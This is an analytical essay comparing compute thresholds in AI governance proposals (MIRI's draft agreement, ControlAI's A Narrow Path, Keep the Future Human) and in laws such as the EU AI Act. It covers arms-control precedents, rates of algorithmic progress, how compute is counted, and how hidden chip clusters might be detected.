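Scher and colleagues give the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as an example of a limit on the size of a single event. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The two countries had agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because these were hard to detect. Scher and colleagues argue that the 1974 cap made it harder to develop larger warheads. They also favor numerical caps because a vaguer rule would lead to arguments over its interpretation.

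The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, took until 1990 to enter into force, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to verify the size of each other's explosions. A 150-kiloton explosion did the same damage in 1990 as in 1974, but the danger of a 10^24 FLOP training run depends on the algorithms and data. An AI agreement would therefore have to keep changing its compute threshold to maintain the same level of protection.

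The other two treaties are precedents for setting a limit below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, which it listed by name. The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers, which required each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads.

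These treaties are good evidence that rivals will sometimes accept deep cuts. MIRI's draft is less demanding in one respect, because it doesn't require anyone to delete a model. Deletion would be hard to verify anyway, since models, unlike battleships, can be copied. But both treaties left their members with large forces and a balance they could live with, whereas MIRI's agreement would stop the growth of a whole industry, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI.

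The naval treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, and navies responded by building cruisers up to that limit and fitting as much as they could into them. Aguirre expects AI companies to respond to a compute cap in much the same way. Japan later gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

None of the three treaties offers a model for the director-general's 30-day power. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has never been amended, and that countries have dealt with new problems in space by negotiating new treaties. The limits on nuclear tests also changed through new treaties, with a partial ban in 1963, a cap in 1974 and then the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has still not entered into force. The closest precedent Scher and colleagues cite is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which makes technical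 changes easier to adopt than amendments.

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a 2025 talk by a co-author of MIRI's draft, describes the agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as a series that developed over the years. MIRI's example of a path to its own agreement is also gradual. In it, two countries would first declare their most important AI systems and notify each other before large training runs, and only later negotiate a ban at 10^24 FLOP. This follows the history of arms control more closely than an immediate ban would, but it would give developers more time to train models that the agreement would then let them keep.

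## How wide are the gaps between levels, and how fast do they close?

How often an authority has to move its thresholds depends on how far apart they are and how quickly better algorithms close the gap. In all three main plans, the ban threshold is 100 times the threshold where duties begin. The thresholds are 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP in ControlAI's and Aguirre's plans, and 10^22 and 10^24 in MIRI's. The duty at the lower threshold is a licence under ControlAI's plan, approval and monitoring under MIRI's, and only registration under Aguirre's.

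The speed limits in ControlAI's and Aguirre's plans are also a factor of 100 apart. A few other gaps are narrower. MIRI would ban post-training at only ten times the level where monitoring starts, and Aguirre sets his liability threshold at most a tenth of his cap.

At the chip price Heim assumed in 2024, a run at ControlAI's and Aguirre's ban line would cost $500 million to $1 billion, a hundred times as much as a run at their lower line. If a developer started at the lower line and increased its compute fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates the frontier has done, it would reach the ban line in about 2.9 years.

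### Why a factor of 100?

Neither MIRI nor Aguirre gives a reason for the factor of 100. MIRI argues for each of its thresholds separately, and the ratio follows from them. Aguirre explains the size of his lower threshold by comparing it to hardware, very roughly 1,000 H100s computing for several months, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which together cost around $5 million in early 2025. He set the cap separately, above every existing system. ControlAI's brief does not define a ban in FLOP, so it has no such ratio.

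The ratio of 100 probably comes from using round numbers. If every threshold is a power of ten, the ratio between two of them can only be 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Three plans using the same ratio is therefore weak evidence that anyone calculated it.

There is still a reasonable case for a hundredfold gap. Outsiders often have to estimate a run's compute, and Epoch's least certain estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. An error that large could make a run at the lower threshold look like a banned one if the gap were tenfold, but not if it were hundredfold.

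### What the gap does

Under ControlAI's and Aguirre's plans, the gap includes most current frontier models, among them GPT-4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, if Epoch's central estimates are right. But Grok 4 is already at half the cap, and a developer that started there and increased its compute fivefold a year would reach the cap in about five months. Under MIRI's plan, the gap includes only models trained with less compute than DeepSeek-V3.

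The gap can also give an authority warning. A training run on a hidden cluster of 100 H100s at full speed would pass MIRI's lower line after 28 hours and the ban line after 116 days, so inspectors who found the cluster in the first few weeks could stop the run before it reached the ban line. Large developers give less warning, because nothing obliges them to work up from small runs. A company with 100,000 H100s could use 9 × 10^26 FLOP in its first declared run.

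Scher and colleagues also expect the declared runs to keep MIRI's proposed agency "(somewhat) up to date" on any algorithmic progress made despite the restrictions. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP performed like an older model trained with 10^24, the agency would know that someone had found better methods or data, and could adjust the thresholds.

Finally, the gap leaves a margin for error about runs that nobody checks. Someone training below MIRI's lower line would need methods 100 times more efficient than today's to match a current run at the ban line. MIRI also wants a margin above the ban line, which Scher and colleagues set at 10^24 partly because that leaves "a buffer against algorithmic progress" between the largest permitted run and a dangerous one. Better algorithms shrink both margins at the same rate.

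### How quickly algorithms improve

The rate of algorithmic progress here means the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Ho and colleagues estimate that it has historically been about 3. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated about 6, and MIRI estimated 16 to 60 for developers catching up with results that others had already reached.

MIRI's estimate is higher partly because it measures how fast developers catch up to a result someone else has already achieved. A developer that is catching up knows the result is possible, can copy published methods and may be able to train on the outputs of a stronger model. A small developer trying to match last year's large run has these advantages, so the catch-up rate is a better guide to how fast the gap between two thresholds closes. It is a poorer guide to how soon anyone could build superintelligence with a small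 run, because nobody has built it with a large one.

The number of years a gap lasts is the logarithm of its size divided by the logarithm of the yearly rate. At a rate of 3, for example, a 100-fold gap lasts log 100 / log 3 = 4.2 years. After that, a new model trained at the lower line would match a model trained at the ban line when the rules began. The last column of the table shows where MIRI's ban line would have to be after three years to allow no more capability than it did at the start.

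| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Hundredfold gap closes after | Tenfold gap closes after | Equivalent of a 10^24 ban line after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 6 times | Epoch AI, December 2025 | 2.6 years | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 16 times | MIRI, December 2025, low estimate | 1.7 years | 0.8 years | 2.4 × 10^20 |
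| 60 times | MIRI, December 2025, high estimate | 1.1 years | 0.6 years | 4.6 × 10^18 |

At a rate of 6 or more, the equivalent ban line is below 10^22 after three years. MIRI would now let anyone train below 10^22 without telling the authorities.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Progress is steady. In reality it comes partly in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the model design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, about two years of average progress.
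- The improvements work equally well at both ends of the gap. A method that only pays off in very large runs would not help a developer at the lower line.
- Small developers can get the new methods. If a company keeps a discovery secret, the gap closes for that company first.
- Matching an older model's measured performance means matching its dangers. Reinforcement learning, and computation spent while a model is in use, make this less certain.
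- Authorities count compute the same way as the researchers who measured the rate. Aguirre's rule on distillation would remove part of the apparent saving.

The transformer figure shows how much the first assumption matters. Two years of steady threefold progress would use up a factor of 9, and a transformer-sized discovery would raise that to 65. The authority would then have less than five months of protection left, when it had expected more than two years. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that steady threefold progress would give plenty of signs that the agreement was becoming unstable, but a sudden innovation might give very little warning.

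MIRI's plan would weaken the most when the gap closes. ControlAI's prohibitions and Aguirre's approvals depend on capability, so they would still apply below the compute thresholds. Under MIRI's plan, nobody would inspect a run below 10^22 FLOP, and anyone would be allowed to own a cluster large enough for it.

Clusters have the same problem. Scher and colleagues point out that at a rate of 3, the size of cluster an authority must monitor also falls threefold each year. MIRI's proposal starts at 16 H100s, so the equivalent would be about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. At a rate of 16, it would fall to one chip in a year. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

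### Lowering the lines

An authority could lower its thresholds to match the progress it observes. MIRI's draft and Keep the Future Human both allow this, but neither sets a timetable. A fixed schedule, such as dividing every threshold by three each year, would spare governments from debating each reduction and let developers plan ahead.

It would also bring small users into the system. If MIRI's lower line fell threefold a year from 10^22 FLOP, it would reach 3.7 × 10^20 after three years. One H100 at full speed can do that much computation in about four days, for under $200 at the price Heim assumed. A student could have to declare a run to the authority and wait for American and Chinese inspectors to approve it in person. If the authority instead lowered only the ban line, the monitored tier would shrink threefold each year and vanish after 4.2 years.

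A schedule also has to assume a rate, and the estimates vary too widely to assume one safely. If the schedule assumed a factor of 6 per year and the true factor was 3, the thresholds would be eight times lower than necessary after three years. If it assumed 3 and the true factor was 16, they would be about 150 times too high. An authority could correct the schedule using tests on monitored models, but a developer working in secret would not submit a model for testing.

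At some point the thresholds would be too low to enforce. A reader of MIRI's post on its thresholds thinks superintelligence could possibly be built with 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100. The reader argues that a limit that low would be very impractical to enforce, so a plan should avoid needing one. If MIRI's ban threshold had to fall 16-fold a year, it would be almost that low within three years.

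Governments may also find it hard to lower a threshold once companies have built businesses around it. LawAI, a research organisation that studies law and AI, says compute thresholds may become obsolete as efficiency improves and will probably need updating. A commenter in the forum thread *On the Gladstone Report*, about a report commissioned by the US State Department, thinks regulators are very unlikely ever to lower a threshold.

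Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators use compute thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because efficiency gains make it increasingly difficult to track a fixed level of capability. Such a threshold has to rise with the frontier, even as algorithms improve, or it will cover more and more ordinary models. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year while the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold, the ratio of a threshold that follows the frontier to one that follows a fixed danger grows 15-fold each year. A plan that uses its notification threshold to find the leading developers and its ban threshold to stop a particular danger would have to raise the first and lower the second until they met.

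### Restricting research

MIRI mainly proposes slowing the progress itself. Its draft would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. If this reduced the yearly rate of progress from 3x to 1.5x, a hundredfold gap would last about 11 years instead of 4.2. For the gap to last the 20 years that ControlAI wants its measures to work, the rate would have to stay below about 1.26x.

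Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because relatively few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills for such work. Governments would monitor them through interviews and intelligence gathering, and would protect whistleblowers. The whitelist checks on declared runs could also expose forbidden research. Scher and colleagues cite existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents.

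These precedents apply only in part, because nuclear weapons research needs rare materials and large facilities, whereas someone could test a new training method with runs below 10^22 FLOP, which MIRI leaves unmonitored. Enforcing the restriction would therefore depend more on monitoring people than chips, at least until someone used the new method in a larger run.

The restriction would also take time to have its full effect. The whitelist would still permit older algorithms, and many developers would not yet be using the best ones. As the best ones spread, small developers could keep catching up even if nobody invented anything new. Scher and colleagues also worry about entirely different ways of building AI that need far less compute, which would defeat the thresholds even if current methods improved slowly.

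The restrictions would burden researchers first. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and expect the rules to be somewhat broad within AI, though they hope for negligible damage outside it. Much ordinary research makes training cheaper, which helps universities and small companies but could bring that research under the ban. Tracking researchers could also lead to abuse, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

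ControlAI's brief would stop AI systems from improving other AI systems, but it wouldn't ban people from doing the same work. Aguirre's main provisions don't restrict research on algorithms. He allows that compute might become "largely irrelevant" as a measure, in which case governments would need more detailed rules based on risk or capability.

### Leaving a wider margin

A plan could start with a wider gap and change it less often. The gap must be at least the yearly rate raised to the power of the number of years between reviews. MIRI's review conferences are three years apart, so a hundredfold gap is more than enough at a rate of 3, which requires a gap of 27, but too small at a rate of 6, which requires 216. A hundredfold gap is just enough at a rate of about 4.6, which is above Ho's estimate and below the newer ones.

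Lowering MIRI's monitoring line from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP would widen the gap below the ban line to a factor of 1,000. That would add 2.1 years if the gap closes by a factor of 3 a year, but only about seven months if it closes by a factor of 60 a year. It would also require someone with a single H100 to declare a run after about twelve days. Raising the ban line would widen the gap without burdening small developers, but it would immediately permit more dangerous models.

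No practical gap would last for decades at these rates. For a gap to last 20 years at a growth rate of 3x per year, the ban threshold would have to be about 3.5 billion times the licensing threshold. With a ban at 10^27 FLOP, developers would then need a licence for any run longer than about five minutes on one H100.

The commenter on the Gladstone report argues instead for a wider margin above the ban line. Regulators are unlikely to lower a threshold later, so the commenter thinks they should set it well below what current algorithms would suggest, perhaps low enough to exclude GPT-4. The commenter expects people who don't follow the argument to find that ridiculously low. MIRI's ban line is already low enough to exclude GPT-4, since Epoch's estimate of that model's training compute is 10 to 40 times higher. Each further tenfold cut would add 2.1 years of margin at Ho's rate of algorithmic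 progress, but it would also ban additional useful models.

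## Do the levels line up across plans and laws?

The levels don't line up. MIRI would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. ControlAI would start licensing runs at 10^25, and Aguirre would start registering them at the same level, so MIRI's ban would start below the lowest tier in either of the other plans. The laws in force use some of the same numbers as the plans but impose lighter duties at those levels.

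### Four runs compared

Suppose four developers each train a new language model from scratch, using 10^23, 5 × 10^24, 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP. At the chip price Heim assumed, the smallest run costs $50,000 to $100,000 and the largest $1 billion to $2 billion. The 5 × 10^24 run uses about as much compute as OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B. Some rules set thresholds at exactly 10^23 or 10^26, so the table treats those two runs as slightly above them. It also assumes that Illinois uses the same threshold as California and New York.

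| | 10^23 | 5 × 10^24 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues | declare, get written approval, accept monitoring | banned | banned | banned |
| *A Narrow Path* | no training licence | no training licence | training licence | banned |
| Keep the Future Human | no duty based on compute | no duty based on compute | register the run | banned |
| EU AI Act | documentation and other duties for general-purpose models | same as for 10^23 | notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks | same as for 10^26 |
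| California, New York and Illinois | none | none | duties on the company, heavier if it is large | same as for 10^26 |

The table leaves out duties that depend on what a model can do. ControlAI would prohibit certain capabilities in models of any size, and Aguirre would require approval for any system that is strongly autonomous, general and intelligent. An ordinary chatbot trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would need no licence under either plan, but MIRI's draft would ban training it.

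MIRI's draft requires approval for training runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, and ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for runs from 10^25 to 10^27, so no run would need permission under both. If a government joined MIRI's agreement and also set up ControlAI's regulator, the regulator would have no ordinary training runs to license. It could still license data centres, applications of existing models, and any large medical or driving systems that MIRI's agency had exempted.

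The hardware rules narrow the gap for a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Finishing that run in 30 days takes about 1,900 H100s at full speed. ControlAI would require a licence for any data centre above about 100 H100s, and the operator would have to check who the customer was. Aguirre would require regular permission from a remote governor, because the cluster exceeds 10^18 FLOP/s. A regulator might know about the run, but neither plan would let it block the run on the basis of its size. The 10^23 run needs about 40 H100s for a month, which is too few for either plan's hardware rules but more than twice the 16 that MIRI would allow outside a monitored facility.

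All three plans ban training above 10^27 FLOP, and none of the laws does. The plans and the EU all set a threshold at 10^25, but they attach different requirements to it. The EU requires the developer to notify the Commission, Aguirre would require it to register the run, and ControlAI would make it wait for permission.

A reader of MIRI's post on its thresholds warned that officials might reject 10^24 as politically out of bounds, because current laws don't treat models of that size as frontier models or systemic risks. The reader thought lawmakers had chosen their numbers for political feasibility, not safety. MIRI replied that it hoped its safety analysis would be useful to current regulators too. Neither gave evidence of lawmakers' motives, and the laws' purpose may be enough to explain why their thresholds are higher. Pistillo and colleagues discuss thresholds as a way to identify the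 models that warrant regulators' attention. A threshold near the frontier works well for that purpose, but it would be too high for a plan that aims to stop development below the frontier.

MIRI's number is less unusual among draft treaties. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, earlier proposals would start regulating at 10^21 FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil), 10^23 (Tolga Bilge), 10^24 (Robert Trager and colleagues) and 10^25 (PauseAI). Bilge would also ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models between 10^23 and that limit. The bans at 10^27 are unusually high compared with these drafts.

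### The same number, counted differently

Two plans can set the same threshold but cover different models because they count compute differently. For a model trained once on human-written data, the total in Keep the Future Human equals the figure developers usually quote. For other models it can be higher, because Aguirre also counts data preparation and the compute behind any other AI model that contributed. He traces this compute back to the last point where a person significantly changed the material, and assumes that an earlier computation mattered unless there is a clear reason to think it didn't.

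Under this rule, a fairly small run can produce a banned model. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on text written by two larger models, each trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Aguirre would count about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP for the new model, which exceeds his cap even though each of the three runs was below it.

Aguirre's rule also causes trouble for developers who train on recent web pages, since chatbots wrote some of the text. Under a strict reading, a small model's total could include GPT-4's compute and pass 10^25 because of pages that its developer never identified as machine-written. Under the forum proposal that counts a model's whole history, developers can skip the tracing if they start from random parameters and use only data that provably existed before September 2021, but the resulting model would know nothing about later events.

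MIRI's draft counts each training run separately and includes only the computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so generating training data with another model doesn't count. But its definition of a training run includes large hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many trial models to find the best settings. Suppose a developer trains 50 trial models with 3 × 10^22 FLOP each and keeps the best one. If inspectors treat the search as a single run, it uses 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and is illegal under the draft. Aguirre would count only the 3 × 10^22 FLOP used to train the model it kept, provided that a person decided which models to discard.

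Number formats matter too, because developers can save time and memory by using fewer bits for each number. Scher and colleagues use the higher of the raw count and its 16-bit equivalent. If the agency converts in proportion to the number of bits, as the draft does when it measures chips, 10^24 operations count as 2 × 10^24 at 32 bits but still as 10^24 at 8 bits. The EU AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation doesn't depend on the format, so both runs would count as 10^24 under the Act.

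Under MIRI's draft, whether a run is legal can depend on the model's age. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP that trains a new model from scratch needs approval. The same amount of training on a model from before the agreement counts as post-training and is banned because it exceeds the 10^23 limit. Scher and colleagues say they intend this limit for older models, but their wording also covers post-training of new ones, so negotiators would have to decide whether to include those. Aguirre would add the run's compute to the compute used for the original model. If that model were DeepSeek-V3, the total would be about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer would not have to register anything based on compute.

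ControlAI's brief doesn't say how to count training compute, so a developer that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^24 for post-training couldn't tell whether it needed a training licence. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, in the full plan Miotti and his co-authors prefer compute to the number of parameters because compute is easier to monitor, but they see some promise in measuring the amount and quality of training data.

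The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk based on the cumulative compute used to train it. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, but doesn't mention the compute that trained the model generating the data. If that compute doesn't count, the company that learned from two larger models would count somewhat more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU, less than a hundredth of its total under Aguirre's plan. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

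New York adds the compute used in later fine-tuning to the original run's total. However a law or plan counts compute, every threshold needs rules against splitting a run into smaller pieces to stay under it.

### Labels that hide the duty

Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten compare the plans' thresholds in *How to Catch a GPU*. They call the lower threshold in each plan "regulated", and explain in a note that this means licensing for ControlAI and Aguirre but monitoring for MIRI. These labels are misleading for two of the three plans.

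Under Article IV of MIRI's draft, a developer can't start a run in this tier without written approval, so the tier works like a licence. Koopmanschap and Barten recognise this elsewhere in the paper, where they list approval before training among MIRI's policies. MIRI contributed to the confusion by naming its lower line the "Monitored Threshold". Aguirre's lower line has the opposite problem, since crossing it only obliges the developer to register. A reader going by the labels would think Aguirre is stricter than MIRI just above the lower line, but MIRI is stricter there.

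Other words also vary in meaning. Registration under Aguirre's plan concerns a training run, whereas in New York a company files details about itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets a "Danger Threshold" at 10^21 FLOP, a run that costs perhaps $1,000. Despite its name, the threshold marks the start of duties such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. The bans differ too. MIRI's agency could exempt some uses, while Aguirre's cap would apply to everyone until an international agreement lifted it.

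A more useful comparison is whether a developer can start training before the authority answers. The EU's law allows this, and so does New York's once the developer has filed its statement and paid its fees. Under Aguirre's plan, a developer can start once it has registered, unless it expects to build a system that needs approval. Under ControlAI's and MIRI's plans, it has to wait. In deciding whether to refuse, ControlAI's regulator would assess how the developer planned to control risks, whereas MIRI's inspectors would mainly check the code against a list of permitted techniques.

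### Why the numbers differ

The plans' dates explain little of the thousandfold difference between their bans. Aguirre published his essay about eight months before MIRI published its draft. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 2.1 at Ho's rate of threefold a year, or about 15 at sixtyfold a year, MIRI's highest estimate for developers catching up. Frontier training runs grew over those months, so Aguirre's method of setting the cap above every existing model would have produced a higher number by November, not a lower one.

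*A Narrow Path* sets its ban at 10^27 FLOP, but two of its authors, Miotti and Bilge, had earlier proposed much lower limits. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty would have started regulation at 10^21 FLOP and a moratorium at 10^24, the same figure as MIRI's ban. Bilge had proposed a limit of 2.5 × 10^25 in an earlier treaty. The new ban is a thousand times higher than Miotti's and forty times higher than Bilge's. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year, growth between late 2023 and April 2025 would account for only about a tenfold increase. The ban may be higher because *A Narrow Path* also relies on other safeguards, including licences, whereas the 2023 treaty used compute as the initial proxy for what a model could do.

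The ban also serves a different purpose in MIRI's plan than in the other two. MIRI relies almost entirely on the ban to stop development before anyone builds an AI that can automate AI research, so its threshold has to be low. In the other two plans, the ban only has to stop what gets past the licences and other rules, so its threshold can be higher. A reader who expects those rules to fail should prefer a lower threshold even without accepting the rest of MIRI's argument.

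That expectation depends on how far one trusts regulators. Scher and colleagues don't think anyone can license advanced AI competently. The UK's AI Security Institute has given them some support by saying, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, that evaluations can't currently certify that a system is safe. A regulator could still refuse developers that failed to show their systems were safe, but it couldn't rely on test results alone. Regulators could make the disagreement more concrete by predicting, before several large runs, what each model would be able to do, then testing the finished models. Repeated wrong predictions would strengthen MIRI's case, though accurate ones for current models wouldn't prove that the method works for much more capable models.

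Only MIRI's plan would restrict people's research on better algorithms, which would help keep its thresholds from becoming outdated. The plans that allow this research set higher thresholds for bans, even though new methods will make the permitted runs more capable. They therefore depend more on lowering the thresholds later and on rules that apply regardless of compute.

### Could the plans be stages of one path?

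MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt its whole agreement at once. Scher and colleagues propose a staged version in Appendix C of their report. It starts with confidence-building and transparency between countries, and adds more demanding steps as political will grows. They argue that staging lets governments act before being ready for a full halt. The intermediate stages could use thresholds from the other plans and from existing laws.

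Reporting rules are the easiest to combine. A government could lower its reporting threshold from the 10^26 FLOP in American state laws to the 10^25 used by the EU and Aguirre, and eventually to MIRI's 10^22. Each step would cover more developers and keep all earlier duties in place. The United States would first need a rule that covers individual runs, because the state laws mainly require information about companies. Without one, it couldn't reliably notify China of large American runs, which is one of the first steps in MIRI's example of a gradual path.

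The bans are harder to combine. Keep the Future Human gives a worked example that starts with the cap. The US executive branch asks companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, and signals that it may lift the pause if other countries hosting AI development don't comply. Registration begins within about a year, followed by the creation of an international agency that can lower or raise the limit. This order made sense in early 2025, when a cap at 10^27 wouldn't have interrupted any known run. The agency could later lower the limit to MIRI's 10^24, but until then companies could keep training models between the two limits. MIRI's draft would let people keep using those models, and if any were dangerous, its training limits would come too late to prevent them from being trained.

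Delay would also weaken the final ban. If the stages took three years and the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end would produce as capable a model as a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. MIRI's ban would then permit new models as capable as some that ControlAI would originally have licensed.

Scher and colleagues similarly argue against waiting, because nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities, and delay lets more chips spread and gives governments time to build secret facilities. These points also count against a slow version of their own staged plan. Some stages could be very short, though. They suggest that countries might declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. They concede that even this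 schedule would give countries more opportunity to hide chips.

The plans might fit together better in the opposite order, with MIRI's halt first and ControlAI's licensing second. MIRI would lift its restrictions once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems and experts agreed that the methods worked. A licensing authority would need much the same knowledge to judge a safety case, so the halt could provide time to acquire it. Aguirre's agency could likewise raise its limit if developers could offer something close to provable guarantees of safety. But governments would have to take the hardest step first, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

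## Could each line be enforced?

An authority can enforce a compute threshold only on chips that it knows about and can watch. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. They sort the measures in eight proposals by the problem that each one addresses:

- people misusing chips in buildings that inspectors already monitor
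- new chips leaving the factory for somewhere unmonitored
- existing chips in buildings that nobody has declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden chips would be the first cause of enforcement failure as a threshold falls. The proposals mostly focus on misuse instead. Koopmanschap and Barten's tables list no measures for finding hidden sites in Aguirre's plan or the "Pause Button" paper. *A Narrow Path* would use satellites, aircraft and electricity records to look for them, but would not track chips as factories make them. Only MIRI's draft would move existing chips into monitored buildings.

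### Chips in known places

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could prevent misuse in monitored buildings. Inspectors would have constant access, supported by tamper-proof cameras and meters on the power and network connections. They could rerun a declared job to check that the chips had done what the operator claimed. If they had doubts after that, they could have the operator cut the power to the whole building. A lower threshold would make this more expensive, because more people could break the rules, but inspectors would still be watching each chip.

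Enforcement is harder if chips may still do permitted work. MIRI would let people keep running existing models, which complicates monitoring, as a commenter points out on *Is a pause enforceable?*, the post announcing Koopmanschap and Barten's work. If all AI computing were illegal, a busy chip would be evidence of a violation. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables to hinder training, which with 2025 methods needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does. New training methods could weaken that safeguard.

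The United States and China could also place auditors in each other's leading laboratories, as Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. They say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log the jobs they run, so spotting a forbidden run might be largely trivial. That is plausible for a company whose engineers all use the same systems, but auditors would learn little about a secret project with its own staff and chips.

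New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that an authority could track every AI chip from the factory to a monitored building, and could halt production if tracking failed. Theft in transit is a bigger problem under a lower threshold, because thieves would need fewer chips to exceed it. Scher and colleagues add that China has its own emerging supply chain.

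If tracking worked, authorities would only have to search for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

### Finding hidden sites

Large AI projects need clusters and data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Ben Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) and still think governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, though verifying some would require major investment. How much this helps with hidden sites depends on their size.

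Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. Detection gets much harder below that size. Their evidence comes mainly from cooling, electricity and sales records.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat. The computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but the site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of cooling towers looks unusual from above. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

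Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier shows the same pattern. It recognised every data centre in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to show exactly where detection fails. Inspectors also need to know how many ordinary buildings such a tool would wrongly flag.

Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An electricity company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but the load could belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. A load of 0.1 megawatts looks like that of millions of ordinary businesses.

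Sales records can identify a chip's owner without showing where the chip is. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of data centres covers only large sites and accounts for 15% of the chips. Of the 4.5 million it could not trace to a company, it attributed about 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

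A million chips as fast as H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP in 12 days. They would draw about a gigawatt, so anyone hiding them would probably have to spread them over many sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure is uncertain. It rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a government could generate power off the grid or disguise a building, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They also leave out legal obstacles, consumer graphics cards and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

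Scher and colleagues likewise think intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement is only modest support, because Koopmanschap and Barten built on Scher and colleagues' work.

### What this means for each threshold

A developer with a hidden site can use fewer chips by training for longer. The table shows how long 10,000 H100s would take to reach each threshold at full speed, and how many H100s a developer would need to reach it in a year at half speed. The power figures assume one kilowatt per chip, the ratio used in the 10-megawatt estimate.

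| Threshold | What it triggers | Time on 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | approval and monitoring (MIRI) | 17 minutes | 1 | 1 kilowatt |
| 10^24 FLOP | ban (MIRI) | 28 hours | 63 | 63 kilowatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | licence (ControlAI), registration (Aguirre), ban ("Pause Button" paper) | 12 days | 630 | 0.6 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | ban (ControlAI and Aguirre) | 3.2 years | 63,000 | 63 megawatts |

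Enforcement of a ban at 10^27 can rely heavily on finding large sites. Breaking the ban within a year would take 63,000 H100s, which need six times the power at which satellites start to detect sites well. A smaller site would have to run for many years, giving informants and inspectors more time to find it. Even so, a determined government might be able to conceal 63,000 H100s.

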